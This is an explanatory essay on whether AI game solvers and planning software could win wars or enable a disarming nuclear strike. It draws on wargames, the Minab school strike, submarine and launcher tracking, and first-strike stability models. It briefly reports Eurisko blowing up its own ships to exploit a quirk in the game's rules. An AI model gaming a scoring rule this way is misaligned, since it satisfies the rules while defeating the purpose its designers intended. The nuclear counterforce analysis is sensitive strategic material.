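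The organisers changed the rules for 1982 to reward mobility. Eurisko won again, partly by destroying its own damaged ships so they would not slow the rest of the fleet. Lenat stopped competing after the organisers threatened to end the tournament if the program won a third time. He credited himself with about 60% of the first victory and Eurisko with 40%.

Eurisko's fleets were excellent within the tournament because only the game's rules determined who won. Eurisko blew up its own damaged ships to exploit a quirk in how the game measures speed. A real admiral who did this for the same reason would be sacrificing crews because of a rule that exists only in the game.

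A designer can use the same tendency to find flaws on purpose. *What Happened When I Ran My Sustainment Wargame 1,000 Times?* (Chretien, 2026) describes turning a board game about military supply into software with an AI's help. The first version measured supply routes in straight lines, even through mountains. Repeated runs also revealed "ghost trucks" and artificial stalemates. Chretien, a retired Army officer, recognised these results as absurd, traced each to its cause and corrected it. The method works only if someone can tell an absurd result from a brilliant one, which is harder when the plan is new and nobody has fought that kind of war.

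### The fleet that sank and came back

Millennium Challenge 2002 was a $250 million American exercise that combined live forces with computer simulation. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded Red, a fictional state in the Persian Gulf. He expected Blue, the American side, to intercept his radio messages, so he used motorcycle couriers and signal lights. When the American fleet approached, he suddenly attacked it with massed missiles and swarms of small boats. In the simulation, the fleet lost an aircraft carrier and at least 15 other ships.

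The organisers restored the fleet and carried on. They also restricted Red, for example by telling it to place air defences in the open, where Blue could destroy them, and forbidding it to shoot at aircraft carrying Blue's troops. Van Riper gave up his command and complained publicly that the exercise had become scripted. The organisers replied that thousands of troops were available for only a few weeks and still had other concepts to test. That was a reasonable ground for restarting, but it doesn't justify counting what followed as a Blue victory. The military's own report later acknowledged that the restrictions had ensured Blue's success.

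People still argue about whether Red's attack would have worked. Some critics say the simulation let small boats carry missiles too heavy for them and let couriers deliver messages without realistic delays. If they are right, Van Riper had found a tactic that the simulator overrated, much as a solver would. Otherwise, the organisers set aside the exercise's most valuable result. Trials with real boats and couriers could have settled much of the dispute. Military planners will face the same question whenever a solver proposes a startling plan, and they can't use the plan's score to settle it, because the score comes from the simulator whose accuracy is in doubt.

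### The school in Minab

Even an accurate simulator produces bad recommendations if its input data are wrong. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war on Iran, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor reports that 156 civilians were killed, including 120 children, though other counts differ somewhat.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. According to The New York Times (2026), a fence separated the school from the base by 2016, and satellite images showed public entrances, a painted sports field and blue and pink walls. The Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled the building a military target.

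The Pentagon had the information to correct this. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese report on American press coverage, says that an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military database. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says that, according to CNN's sources, officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence.

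AI's role is less clear. The American command was using Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that combines intelligence and helps staff choose targets. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former officials and others who blamed the people who had compiled the target list over many years. By September, press accounts of the Pentagon's investigation also mentioned excessive reliance on AI. Some staff had apparently expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. According to 凤凰网, Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it.

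These accounts rely heavily on unnamed officials. More than 120 days after the strike, Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released any findings. O'Connor found that the results were still unpublished on 26 November, so nobody outside the government can judge how much the outdated database, the ignored warnings and the software each contributed.

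The Minab strike was a case of targeting, and nobody has suggested that Maven computed an equilibrium or modelled Iran's replies, so the strike is not evidence of how well game-solving methods work. But a solver would depend on the same databases. If its input lists a school as a naval building, it will correctly calculate how best to destroy the building, and low exploitability will not reveal the error.

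### Planning with several models

One remedy is to train the program on games with slightly different weapon ranges, hit rates or repair times, so it can't rely on one exact setting. OpenAI used this method in 2019 to train a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube. The hand could handle a real cube after practising only in simulations with varying friction, sizes and weights. The method protects against errors in the settings that designers vary. But if every version of a simulator wrongly lets lorries drive through mountains, the program will still learn to depend on that route.

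A staff can also prepare for the worst of several models. Suppose Blue doesn't know whether Red's air defences are weak or strong, and has two plans:

| Blue's chance of success | Weak defences | Strong defences |
|---|---|---|
| **Fly straight in** | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| **Go around** | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Going around guarantees at least a 50% chance of success, while flying straight in guarantees only 20%, so a worst-case planner goes around. If the defences turn out to be weak, going around is 30 percentage points less likely to succeed than flying straight in. If intelligence indicates an 80% chance of weak defences, flying straight in succeeds 76% of the time on average and going around 58%, a difference of 18 points. Going around has the better average only when the chance of weak defences is below one half.

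Worst-case planning can also give too much influence to a far-fetched model. Suppose an analyst adds a model in which a secret weapon cuts the direct attack's chance of success to 0.15 and the detour's to 0.1. The direct attack now has the better worst case, so the recommendation changes because of a weapon that probably does not exist. The staff must still use judgment to decide which models belong in the table, since no calculation can settle that.

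The remaining option is to start with the likeliest model and revise it as evidence arrives. Suppose Red shoots down 10% of aircraft if its defences are weak and 40% if they are strong. A staff that began 80% confident of weak defences should be only 50% confident after losing the first aircraft it sends and 20% confident after losing the second, at which point it should route later aircraft around the defences.

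Correcting a wrong model of the war takes time and reliable evidence. A force that commits everything to its opening attack discovers its errors too late, and Red can keep its best defences silent for the first few days so that Blue draws the wrong conclusion. Deception about nuclear forces carries much higher stakes. Staff also have to examine the results. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the greatest risk is that no one checks the answer afterwards, whether a person or a machine made the decision.

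### Data, judgment and the hope of better models

*Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) gives a general reason to expect these problems to last. It divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. *Prediction* means filling in missing information from available data, and *judgment* means deciding what outcomes are worth, which in a game means setting the payoffs. Machine learning makes prediction easier, which makes good data and clear judgment more valuable because decisions need all three.

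| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear judgment** | Machines do well: logistics, administration | Automation is risky: targeting errors |
| **Difficult judgment** | People and machines work together: intelligence, planning | People do better: strategy, command |

A poker program can generate as many hands as it needs, and everyone agrees what a chip is worth. Goldfarb and Lindsay place military strategy and command at the opposite extreme, where good data are scarce and people disagree about what matters. They also expect enemies to respond to good predictions by changing the problem, corrupting the data or attacking the political unity behind the other side's judgments. They therefore think AI could make wars longer and less decisive.

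In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), Lindsay returned to the subject after generative AI had begun to write prose and software. That progress weakens one part of the argument. According to a CSIS article, the line between a machine's prediction and a human's judgment will blur in practice, because whoever summarises the situation also shapes the decision. A language model can already generate questions for a commander about acceptable losses and turn the answers into draft payoffs.

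The best reply to Goldfarb and Lindsay is that AI can make better use of the data that already exist. Albergotti argues that AI would probably have avoided the mistake at Minab, because it can compare far more images and documents than human analysts can, and even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. On this view, the data were plentiful, but people had stored them in separate systems and did not look. Software that checked every target against recent images and public records would fix many such errors. Supporters can add that human staffs also plan with wrong models, often without writing them down, so a simulator only has to be less wrong than a general's mental model.

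This reply is convincing for things that stay put or that engineers can measure, such as buildings, roads and the range of a missile. It is less convincing about how long an army will keep fighting, or how an enemy will respond to a plan it has never seen. Past wars offer few examples of either, and the enemy may behave differently because it knows software is predicting its behaviour. Armed forces could find out how much the newer models have improved by recording a forecast before every large exercise and scoring it afterwards. The most useful scores would come from exercises in which Red, like Van Riper, was free to try something new.

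## Could a computed strategy disarm a nuclear power?

A disarming strike aims to destroy another country's nuclear weapons before it can fire them. Its target is the *second-strike force*, the weapons meant to survive an attack and retaliate. If such a strike were sure to work, it would be a fully decisive strategy, since the victim could not change the result afterwards. A better plan alone could not achieve this, because success depends mostly on what the attacker can see, how fast its weapons arrive and how many it has. AI might improve those things too, and the serious disagreement is about whether it could do so faster than the other side can respond.

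### What the attacker has to get right

Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at a think tank called the Foundation for American Innovation, lists six requirements. As Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, explains, the attacker has to meet all of them at once. One is political, since leaders must be willing to break the taboo on using nuclear weapons. The other five are military:

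| Task | What better planning can improve | What else it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| **Destroy the silos** | Which warheads to aim at which silo | Accuracy, reliability and number of warheads |
| **Destroy the mobile launchers** | Where to look first and which areas to bombard | Radar coverage, decoys, missile flight time |
| **Destroy the submarines** | Search patterns | How far sensors reach under water |
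| **Stop a launch on warning** | The order and timing of the attacks | Flight time, flaws in the enemy's software, backup systems |
| **Intercept surviving missiles** | Which interceptor to fire at which object | Number of interceptors, decoys |

(*Launch on warning* means firing missiles while the attacker's are still in the air.)

The middle column is where a solver could help, but the gains are limited. Suppose an attacker has 150 warheads for 100 silos, and each warhead destroys its silo 90% of the time. A poor plan that sends three warheads to each of 25 silos and one to each of the other 75 leaves 7.5 silos intact on average. The best plan sends two warheads to each of 50 silos and one to each of the other 50, which leaves 5.5. No solver can do better with those weapons, but 50 more warheads would reduce the average to one.

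Timing limits a computed strategy in a similar way. A missile from a submarine near the coast might arrive in 10 minutes, and one from another continent in 30. If the attacker launches both together, the first explosions confirm the attack 20 minutes before the other missiles land. If it times them to land together, the victim can see the first launches half an hour before anything explodes. A solver can choose between these options, but only faster or closer weapons remove the problem.

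### One hundred launchers

If an attacker destroys each of $n$ launchers independently with probability $p$, an average of $n(1-p)$ survive, and the chance that none does is $p^n$. For 100 launchers:

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 99% |

The figure in the first column has to cover every step in destroying a launcher. The attacker must find the launcher, recognise it, hit wherever it is by then, and have a warhead that works. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the chance of destroying any one launcher is only 96%, and the chance of destroying all 100 is below 2%. A second warhead helps if the first is a dud, but not if both are aimed at the wrong place.

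Missile defence makes a disarming strike much more likely to succeed. If each surviving launcher fires one warhead and interceptors stop 90% of them, the chance that nothing gets through rises from 0.6% to 61% in the first row. This is why Pimpale's essay *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* calls missile defence the part that makes the scheme viable.

According to the essay, the current American system has 44 interceptors that each hit 55% of the time. Against five single warheads without decoys, the system could fire eight interceptors at each and stop all five about 99% of the time, if the interceptors fail independently. But one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, as Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the podcast 80,000 Hours in March 2026. The 44 interceptors would stop about 24 of those.

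These figures assume that each failure is independent, and shared causes change the odds a great deal. Suppose all 100 launchers survive if the attacker's tracking software has a certain flaw, none survive otherwise, and the chance of the flaw is 5%. The average number of survivors is still five, but the strike now destroys every launcher 95% of the time. Complete success is therefore far more likely than if the failures were independent, but a failed strike leaves the attacker facing the enemy's entire force.

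The attacker would also have to know that the chance of a flaw was 5% rather than 30%. The software's estimate would be a poor guide, as KataGo's was. Shared failures can also hurt the defender, since one discovery about how launchers leave their garrisons might expose every launcher. Nuclear states guard against this by using several kinds of weapon and by running command networks on different frequencies and software.

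An attacker cannot measure these probabilities by rehearsing. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure. Satellites can practise following real launchers in peacetime, but Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, point out that an enemy may never use all its countermeasures in an exercise. A tracking program could have a perfect record against launchers that were not seriously trying to hide. No one can safely test malware on the enemy's real command network, because the enemy might take it for the start of an attack. An attacker can run any number of trials in a simulator, but those trials rely on assumptions about the enemy.

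### The case that AI could do it

Pimpale's argument is about engineering and doesn't involve a solver for war plans. It starts from the *cost-exchange ratio*, how much one side must spend to cancel out each weapon the other side adds. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side building interceptors loses the race. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the missile still costs $1 million, the advantage reverses. Pimpale expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, mainly by doing the design, analysis and paperwork.

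The evidence offered for a tenfold saving supports a smaller one. In the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly, research and development makes up 28–48% of spending and administration 21–22%. The remaining 31–51% goes on building and launching. If AI did all the research and administration for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold saving also requires building and launching to become roughly three to five times cheaper. Pimpale gives one reason to expect some of this further reduction. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may be worth a few thousand.

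With cheaper hardware, a country could launch a large constellation of radar satellites to find launchers on roads and the wakes of submarines. Satellites with lasers might detect submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones could then follow them. The country could also put tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit to shoot down the missiles that survived. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads. Pimpale estimates that this might reduce the deaths from millions to tens of thousands, and so weaken the taboo against using nuclear weapons. Pimpale thinks an outright hack of a warning system is unlikely, but AI that finds software flaws, as Anthropic's Mythos model does, might delay a response or make commanders doubt what they see.

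A disarming strike is most plausible as a surprise attack in peacetime. Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in garrisons and most of their submarines in port, so nearly all of these weapons are at known locations. The attacker then has to find a few submarines at sea instead of a hundred moving targets. If four submarines are at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each, it has an 81% chance of destroying all four.

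Missiles fired from submarines near the coast could arrive in under ten minutes, and Pimpale estimates that leaders need at least 15 to assess an attack and order a reply. Fetter and Sankaran similarly calculate that the US president must decide at least nine minutes before the warheads land for all the country's land-based missiles to escape destruction. A defender who sees this danger can keep more submarines and launchers away from their bases on ordinary days. That costs money and wears out crews, but it requires no new technology.

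### Oceans, roads and countermeasures

Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argue that nuclear deterrence will probably survive AI. They consider three ways to defeat a second-strike force: destroying the weapons, cutting off the orders to fire them, or shooting down the missiles. In each case, they think AI will help the attacker somewhat, but that physical limits will remain and the defender will respond.

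Submarines are the hardest targets. Seawater blocks radar, and only low-frequency sound travels far through it. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, adds that a search for a moving submarine is unavoidably random, because the submarine may drift into water that the searcher has already checked. If $T$ is the time a sensor needs to sweep the area once, the chance of a detection by time $t$ is, in the simplest model,

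$$P(t)=1-e^{-t/T}.$$

The chance of finding a submarine reaches 95% after $3T$ and 99% after $4.6T$, but never reaches 100%. An attacker looking for five submarines must also keep tracking the first four while it searches for the fifth.

False alarms make submarines harder to track. A search system may have to classify a million faint signals an hour. If it mistakes only one in 100,000 for a submarine, it still produces ten false alarms every hour. Making the sensors less sensitive reduces false alarms, but the system then misses more real submarines. Stefanick cites theoretical work showing that, when false alarms become too dense, tracking software can lose its targets even with unlimited computing power.

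The same physics limits the satellites in Pimpale's scheme. According to Fetter and Sankaran, a fast submarine near the surface raises waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which a radar satellite might detect if the submarine's approximate location were already known. A submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres produces no detectable waves. Pimpale accepts that satellites would detect submarines only occasionally, and relies on underwater drones to keep track of them. Stefanick doubts that drones could do this in the next decade or two, because they lack endurance and can reveal their positions when they communicate.

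The same technology can protect submarines. Russia and China keep theirs fairly close to home, where they can fill the sea with their own sensors. If those sensors detect a hunter at three times the rate that the hunter detects the submarine, they will find the hunter first three times out of four. Stefanick concludes that missile submarines will probably remain reliable for at least 20 years. But they have been vulnerable before. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was often good at following Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean.

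On land, the attacker's sensors have improved more. Ordinary satellite cameras need daylight and clear skies, which they get about 30% of the time, but radar works in all conditions. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that each extra satellite in a military radar constellation would cost about $1 billion. The Finnish company ICEYE now builds radar satellites for $5–10 million each, though each surveys only about a hundredth as much as one of those would. By that rough measure, coverage per dollar has at most doubled. Fetter and Sankaran nonetheless think hundreds or thousands of small satellites could watch the ground almost continuously.

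Knowing where a mobile launcher is when an attacker fires is not enough, because the launcher can move during the 20 to 40 minutes that most long-range missiles take to arrive. The United States does not let its nuclear missiles receive new coordinates in flight, for fear that an enemy would interfere with them. An attacker could instead bombard everywhere the launcher could have gone. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that this takes up to a dozen warheads if the launcher has to stay on one road, and several dozen if it can turn off. At a dozen each, attacking 100 launchers would take 1,200 warheads, twice the roughly 600 that *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* gives for China's whole arsenal.

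Pimpale's small warheads would make a bombardment harder still. The radius of a given level of blast grows with the cube root of a warhead's explosive power, so a warhead a thousand times weaker covers about a hundredth of the area. Small warheads would therefore need near-perfect tracking of their targets until impact.

Many countermeasures are simple. The defender can cover roads with netting, build dummy launchers, drive the real ones faster or play recordings of submarine noise underwater. In the 1980s Soviet engineers worked on a missile truck that looked from the outside like any of the hundreds of thousands of ordinary lorries on the roads.

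Cutting off orders may not prevent retaliation either. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister for use if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to order retaliation if its leaders were dead.

An attacker might still be able to destroy most of an arsenal. Winter-Levy describes a long disagreement about how much that would be worth. Most academic specialists think that destroying 90% of the enemy's weapons achieves little, because the other 10% could still devastate the attacker. American policy has long treated losing two cities as very different from losing 20. By that reasoning, a strike that leaves five of 100 launchers might count as a partial success. The choice between the two views is political, and it would determine the payoffs used in a solver.

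### Geist's case against a war-winning machine

In the 1983 film *WarGames*, a computer called WOPR plans nuclear war for the American military. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, considers what a real WOPR would need in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), which includes a chapter titled "Recipe for a WOPR". It would first need to locate all of the enemy's forces, quickly enough that the launchers are still where it found them. Military leaders have promised something similar for decades. In 1996 the head of the US Air Force predicted that, in the first quarter of the 21st century, it would become possible to find and target anything that moves on the surface of the earth. That period has ended, and the prediction has not come true.

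*More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025), a review of the book, gives Geist's two reasons for doubting that faster computers will change this. The first is that the data may be wrong. A report of a launcher could come from a faulty sensor or be a deliberate deception. The machine therefore needs a theory about which reports to discount, and more reports cannot fully supply one because they may be false too.

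The second reason is computational. Suppose a radar satellite sees 20 trucks on one pass and 20 on the next. There are about $2.4\times10^{18}$ ways to match the two sets, but a computer can use a known mathematical shortcut to find the best match quickly. With three or more passes, the general problem is NP-hard, which most theorists take to mean that no method is fast in every case. Real tracking is even harder, because trucks disappear under bridges and some sightings are false. Extra sensors rule out some possibilities but also add data that the computer must reconcile.

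Lin qualifies this second argument because it applies to the worst cases, and an attacker might face only ordinary ones. Lin also notes that approximate answers may be good enough and often take far less computation. Programs regularly find good solutions to problems that are intractable in theory. Winter-Levy was also unsure about going as far as Geist on this point.

An enemy can try to create hard cases on purpose. In an earlier article, *Military Deception*, Geist and Blumenthal (2019) argue that an enemy can exploit the approximations in tracking software. Unreliable data are the more serious obstacle, because a better algorithm could reduce the computing required but could not supply a missing fact.

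Geist and Blumenthal also expect AI to help the side that hides. They propose "fog of war machines", programs that plan deception automatically. One method trains two neural networks against each other, so that one gets better at making fake sensor readings and the other at spotting them. The fakes might imitate a launcher, or they might be meaningless data that neither people nor software can interpret. Opinio Juris' *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War* (2026) reports that developers are already working on AI that generates false radar, acoustic and thermal signatures.

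The hider has better data than the finder. It can measure its own launchers as closely as it likes and test each disguise against its own sensors, while the finder has to learn from whatever the hider lets it see. The hider cannot inspect the enemy's latest tracking program, however, so it may trust a disguise that no longer works. But it can tolerate more errors than the finder, which must be right about almost every launcher and fails if even a few disguises work.

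Deception cannot protect a launcher once a warhead is on the way to its actual location, and an attacker can also use deception to conceal preparations for a strike. Geist and Blumenthal think the overall effect is unpredictable and that countries would find it harder to judge their rivals' strength.

In an NPR interview reproduced in KBIA's *A new book asks if AI can cause the kinds of nuclear* (2023), Geist says some nuclear wars are winnable, but only against an enemy that lets you win. His example is a president who mistakes a real attack for a false alarm and never retaliates. The attacker in this case has no decisive strategy and wins because the opponent blunders.

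### The shelter game with decoys and better sensors

The shelter game shows how this contest between hiding and finding might go. In the original version, three warheads fired at ten closed shelters destroy the launcher 30% of the time. If a new satellite can detect which shelters contain a vehicle, and the launcher is the only vehicle there, the attacker always succeeds. If the crew then parks dummy launchers in the other nine shelters, the attacker's chance returns to 30%.

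Next, the attacker builds a sensor that labels the real launcher correctly 90% of the time and mistakes each dummy for a real one 10% of the time. The best strategy is to fire first at the vehicles labelled real, choosing at random if there are more than three, and to use any spare warheads on the rest. The table follows the race from there:

| Sensor | Dummies | Attacker's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
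| Detects vehicles but cannot tell them apart | 9 | 30% |
| Right about each vehicle 90% of the time | 9 | 91% |
| Right about each vehicle 90% of the time | 99 | 27% |
| Right about each vehicle 99% of the time | 99 | 97% |
| Right about each vehicle 99% of the time | 999 | 30% |

Each time the attacker makes its sensor's errors ten times rarer, the crew can offset this with about ten times as many dummies, each of which needs a place to stand. The winner depends on which improvement costs less, as in Pimpale's cost-exchange ratio. If AI made sensors cheaper much faster than the defender could build dummies, the attacker would gain the advantage.

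The 97% in the fourth row is still far too low for a disarming strike. An attacker who faced 100 such launchers, each with its own 99 dummies, would need 300 warheads and would have only about a 4% chance of destroying all the launchers. The attacker can also measure the sensor's accuracy only against dummies it knows about, and a new type of dummy could quickly reduce its odds to those in the first row.

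A solver can calculate the best play in every row, but the rule it finds is simple enough for a competent officer to work out. The large changes in the last column all come from sensors and dummies.

### If one side pulls far ahead

Most reassuring arguments assume that the defender has time to respond. Winter-Levy says it matters how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage and how fast the threatened country adapts. If the advantage arrives much faster than the country can adapt, the country could be vulnerable for a time, even though it would eventually have closed the gap. Pimpale estimates that a country with a large enough lead could build the necessary forces in two to five years, and could answer the defender's countermeasures faster than the defender could invent new ones.

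AI is ahead of the schedule in Pimpale's essay, which forecasts that programs will complete software tasks lasting several days in the early 2030s. By late 2026 the best models often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But engineers must still build and test hardware. If physical tests and construction take 40% of a ten-year programme and AI cannot speed them up, the programme lasts at least four years, even if AI does everything else instantly. Pimpale also expects experiments to become the bottleneck.

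A sudden lead would matter most for capabilities that a country can acquire by changing its software. Intelligence agencies already hold more satellite images and intercepted signals than their analysts can examine. A much better model might find launchers in that material within days, with no new satellites or ships to warn the other side. Better software for finding flaws in command networks would be equally hard to notice. The defender's safest response is to vary its routines and add decoys before it has any evidence of a breakthrough.

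The parts of the scheme that deal with the hardest problems are much more visible. An attacker could hardly put 100,000 interceptors into orbit, or fill an ocean with drones, without anyone noticing. Pimpale suggests hiding orbital weapons inside something innocent-looking, such as a data centre in space, but admits that a single spy could reveal the plan. While the attacker was building these systems, the defender could disperse its launchers and put up netting, neither of which requires advanced AI.

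Even a country with a lead would have to trust an untested system. Lalwani imagines officials telling the president that an AI system has located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty, and doubts that the president would simply believe it. Acting on the claim would mean launching hundreds or perhaps thousands of nuclear weapons in an operation nobody had ever tried. For four years after 1945, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons and faced no risk of nuclear retaliation, yet it did not use them to disarm the Soviet Union.

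A new way to detect slow, deep submarines from a distance would do the most to change these conclusions, because it would remove the best protection that second-strike forces have. AI might help physicists find one. The next most important development would be cheap interceptors that could distinguish warheads from decoys, because they would let an attacker survive retaliation after an imperfect strike. A solver would become valuable only after that, when the attacker had accurate information and enough weapons and needed to coordinate thousands of them within minutes. Until then, even the best planning software would mostly give a government a more precise estimate of how likely its strike was to fail, and only if its model of the enemy was right.

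## Could planning software make a first strike more likely even if it cannot deliver one?

A government can start a nuclear war with a plan that will fail if its leaders believe the plan will work or think that waiting would be worse. Planning software could therefore be dangerous even if it never finds a way to disarm an enemy. It might lead a government to overrate its own attack or to fear a rival's, and a government that fears attack might prepare to fire its missiles at the first warning. The theory behind these worries dates from the Cold War, and there is little direct evidence about software.

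### The burglar downstairs

The economist Thomas Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational players could end up in a war that neither wants. In a later book version, Schelling (1980) imagines going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave. But either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

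Schelling gives peace a value of 1 to each side and a simultaneous attack a value of 0. A successful surprise attack is worth $h$ to the attacker and $-h$ to the victim. Suppose there is a chance $P$ that the rival will attack without good reason, whether by mistake, out of madness or from a secret preference for war. Attacking is then worth $(1-P)h$ on average and waiting is worth $(1-P)-Ph$, so waiting is better as long as

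$$P<1-h.$$

A leader can tolerate a 50% chance that the rival will attack if $h$ is 0.5, but only a 10% chance if $h$ is 0.9. Software that raised $h$ from 0.5 to 0.9 would therefore turn a tolerable 20% suspicion into a reason to attack. The same happens if the leader merely believes that $h$ has risen.

A solver built for zero-sum games would get this problem wrong. When the two sides are evenly matched, a zero-sum model has to give peace a value of 0, because the two sides cannot both come out ahead. Attacking is then better than waiting for any $h$ above zero, whatever the rival does. The Pentagon has requested planning software for zero-sum games, though the published topic does not concern nuclear crises. A staff that used such software in a nuclear crisis would leave out the main reason for restraint, which is that both sides can gain from peace.

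Schelling also found that rational players do not escalate to war step by step. If both sides know the two values of $P$ and both values are below the limit, neither side has a reason to attack, and further reasoning about what the other side thinks does not change that. If one value is above the limit, both sides attack immediately. A gradual spiral requires players who respond to fear by becoming somewhat more likely to attack. A nervous burglar does this, and so does a country that makes its warning system more sensitive, because a system that misses fewer real attacks also raises more false alarms.

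Suppose each side's risk of launching by mistake is 1% plus half of the other side's risk. Both risks settle at 2%. If each side instead adds 90% of the other's risk, both settle at 10%. *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (Wilson, 2019) traces this part of Schelling's theory to his early work on how national economies respond to shocks.

The danger was topical in 1958. Studies at RAND had warned that a surprise attack could destroy American bombers on the ground, and by October 1957 the Air Force was putting up to a third of them on 15-minute alert. This protected the bombers but meant that some would take off on false alarms. Wilson reports that Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, described how American bombers launched by mistake might meet Soviet bombers over the Arctic, and each fleet would conclude that the other was attacking.

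### Putting a price on waiting

In the 1980s Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general at RAND, helped develop a way to calculate first-strike stability. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) defines this as the condition in which neither superpower sees the other as having a motive to strike first in a crisis. It compares the expected outcome of striking with that of waiting and perhaps suffering the enemy's first strike, whereas theories of deterrence usually compared striking with remaining at peace.

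In a memoir that RAND published in 2008, Kent gives the cost of a nuclear war to one side as

$$C=D_{\text{self}}+L\,(1-D_{\text{enemy}}).$$

Each $D$ is the share of what a country values, such as its people and industry, that the war destroys. $L$ is how much a leader minds leaving the enemy undamaged, and Kent set it at 0.3.

Suppose a country that strikes second would suffer damage of 0.9 and inflict 0.8. Its cost is 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.96. The table compares this with the cost of striking first, before and after the leader concludes from a program's output that hardly any enemy missiles would survive.

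| Leader's belief about striking first | Damage suffered | Damage inflicted | Cost | Cost ÷ 0.96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the program's advice** | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| **After the program's advice** | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Kent multiplies the cost of going second by the chance that the enemy will strike. If peace costs nothing, a leader who wants the lowest average cost should strike only when that chance is greater than the ratio in the last column. Before the advice, the leader would have to be more than 86% sure that an attack was coming, but the advice lowers that threshold to 14%.

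The ratio falls whether or not the program is right. If the leader puts the chance of an enemy attack at 20%, the expected loss from waiting is 0.19. The loss from striking appears to be 0.13, but if the program is wrong, it is actually 0.83, more than four times the expected loss from waiting.

Canavan (1997) points out in *Costs of Strikes Between Vulnerable Missile Forces* that the choice of $L$ is partly arbitrary, but it makes little difference here and matters far less than the leader's belief about retaliation. If $L$ is 0, the ratio falls from 0.89 to 0.11, and if $L$ is 1, it falls from 0.82 to 0.18.

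Kent multiplied the two countries' ratios to get a single index of stability, where 1 means that neither gains by striking first. He designed the index to compare forces, and left out stress, bad information and mistaken estimates of the enemy's intentions because he thought nobody could quantify them. A persuasive but mistaken program would do its damage through these same factors. Two countries could have an index near 1 while one leader, misled by such a program, believed the ratio was 0.14.

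The calculations produced some useful surprises. Kent and colleagues found that the superpowers' forces were not unduly unstable, and that cutting the number of weapons could reduce stability if the remaining ones were easier to destroy. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, concluded that nationwide missile defences, built in competition with the other side's missiles, generally reduce stability.

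Planning software that made better use of interceptors could increase the temptation to strike first without improving the attack itself, because a defence that cannot stop a full attack may still stop what is left of an enemy's force after a first strike. In an example from the RAND memoir, each superpower can intercept 3,800 warheads. If the Soviet Union strikes first, the United States has 3,800 warheads left to fire back, and the Soviet defence stops them all. If the Soviet Union waits, it could face all 5,000 American warheads, and 1,200 would get through.

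### How leaders might reason themselves into it

Few leaders would decide on nuclear war by comparing two costs. *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking* (Davis, 1989) instead uses short stories that lead plausibly to a first strike. Davis, who later co-wrote the RAND critique of combat models, wrote the stories, compared them with research on human error, and then sorted the characters' reasons into a diagram.

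Most of the reasons had more to do with desperation or fatalism than with calculated gain. Davis identifies several "dangerous ideas", including the beliefs that total war is inevitable and imminent, and that the enemy is almost certain to strike first if we don't. Someone who accepts either idea may strike even with a plan that offers little hope. Software could accidentally encourage the second idea, because worst-case planning assumes that the enemy will do whatever hurts most, and a tired official could easily mistake that assumption for a forecast.

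Davis also expected leaders in a crisis to weigh odds erratically. They might dwell on the worst case when rejecting an option and on the best case when desperate, and people tend to ignore unlikely events altogether. As the example of the 100 launchers showed, a single shared flaw can make a disarming strike fail completely, and a desperate leader may ignore that possibility. If a program gives the flaw a 5% chance and otherwise predicts no retaliation, the average loss with the figures above is 0.07 and the ratio is also about 0.07. If the true chance is 30%, the ratio is 0.28.

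People also tend to trust machines too much. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the political scientist and former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz (2026) describes experiments on this "automation bias". People with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse on a monitoring task than people without one. Some followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and other indicators that were entirely accurate.

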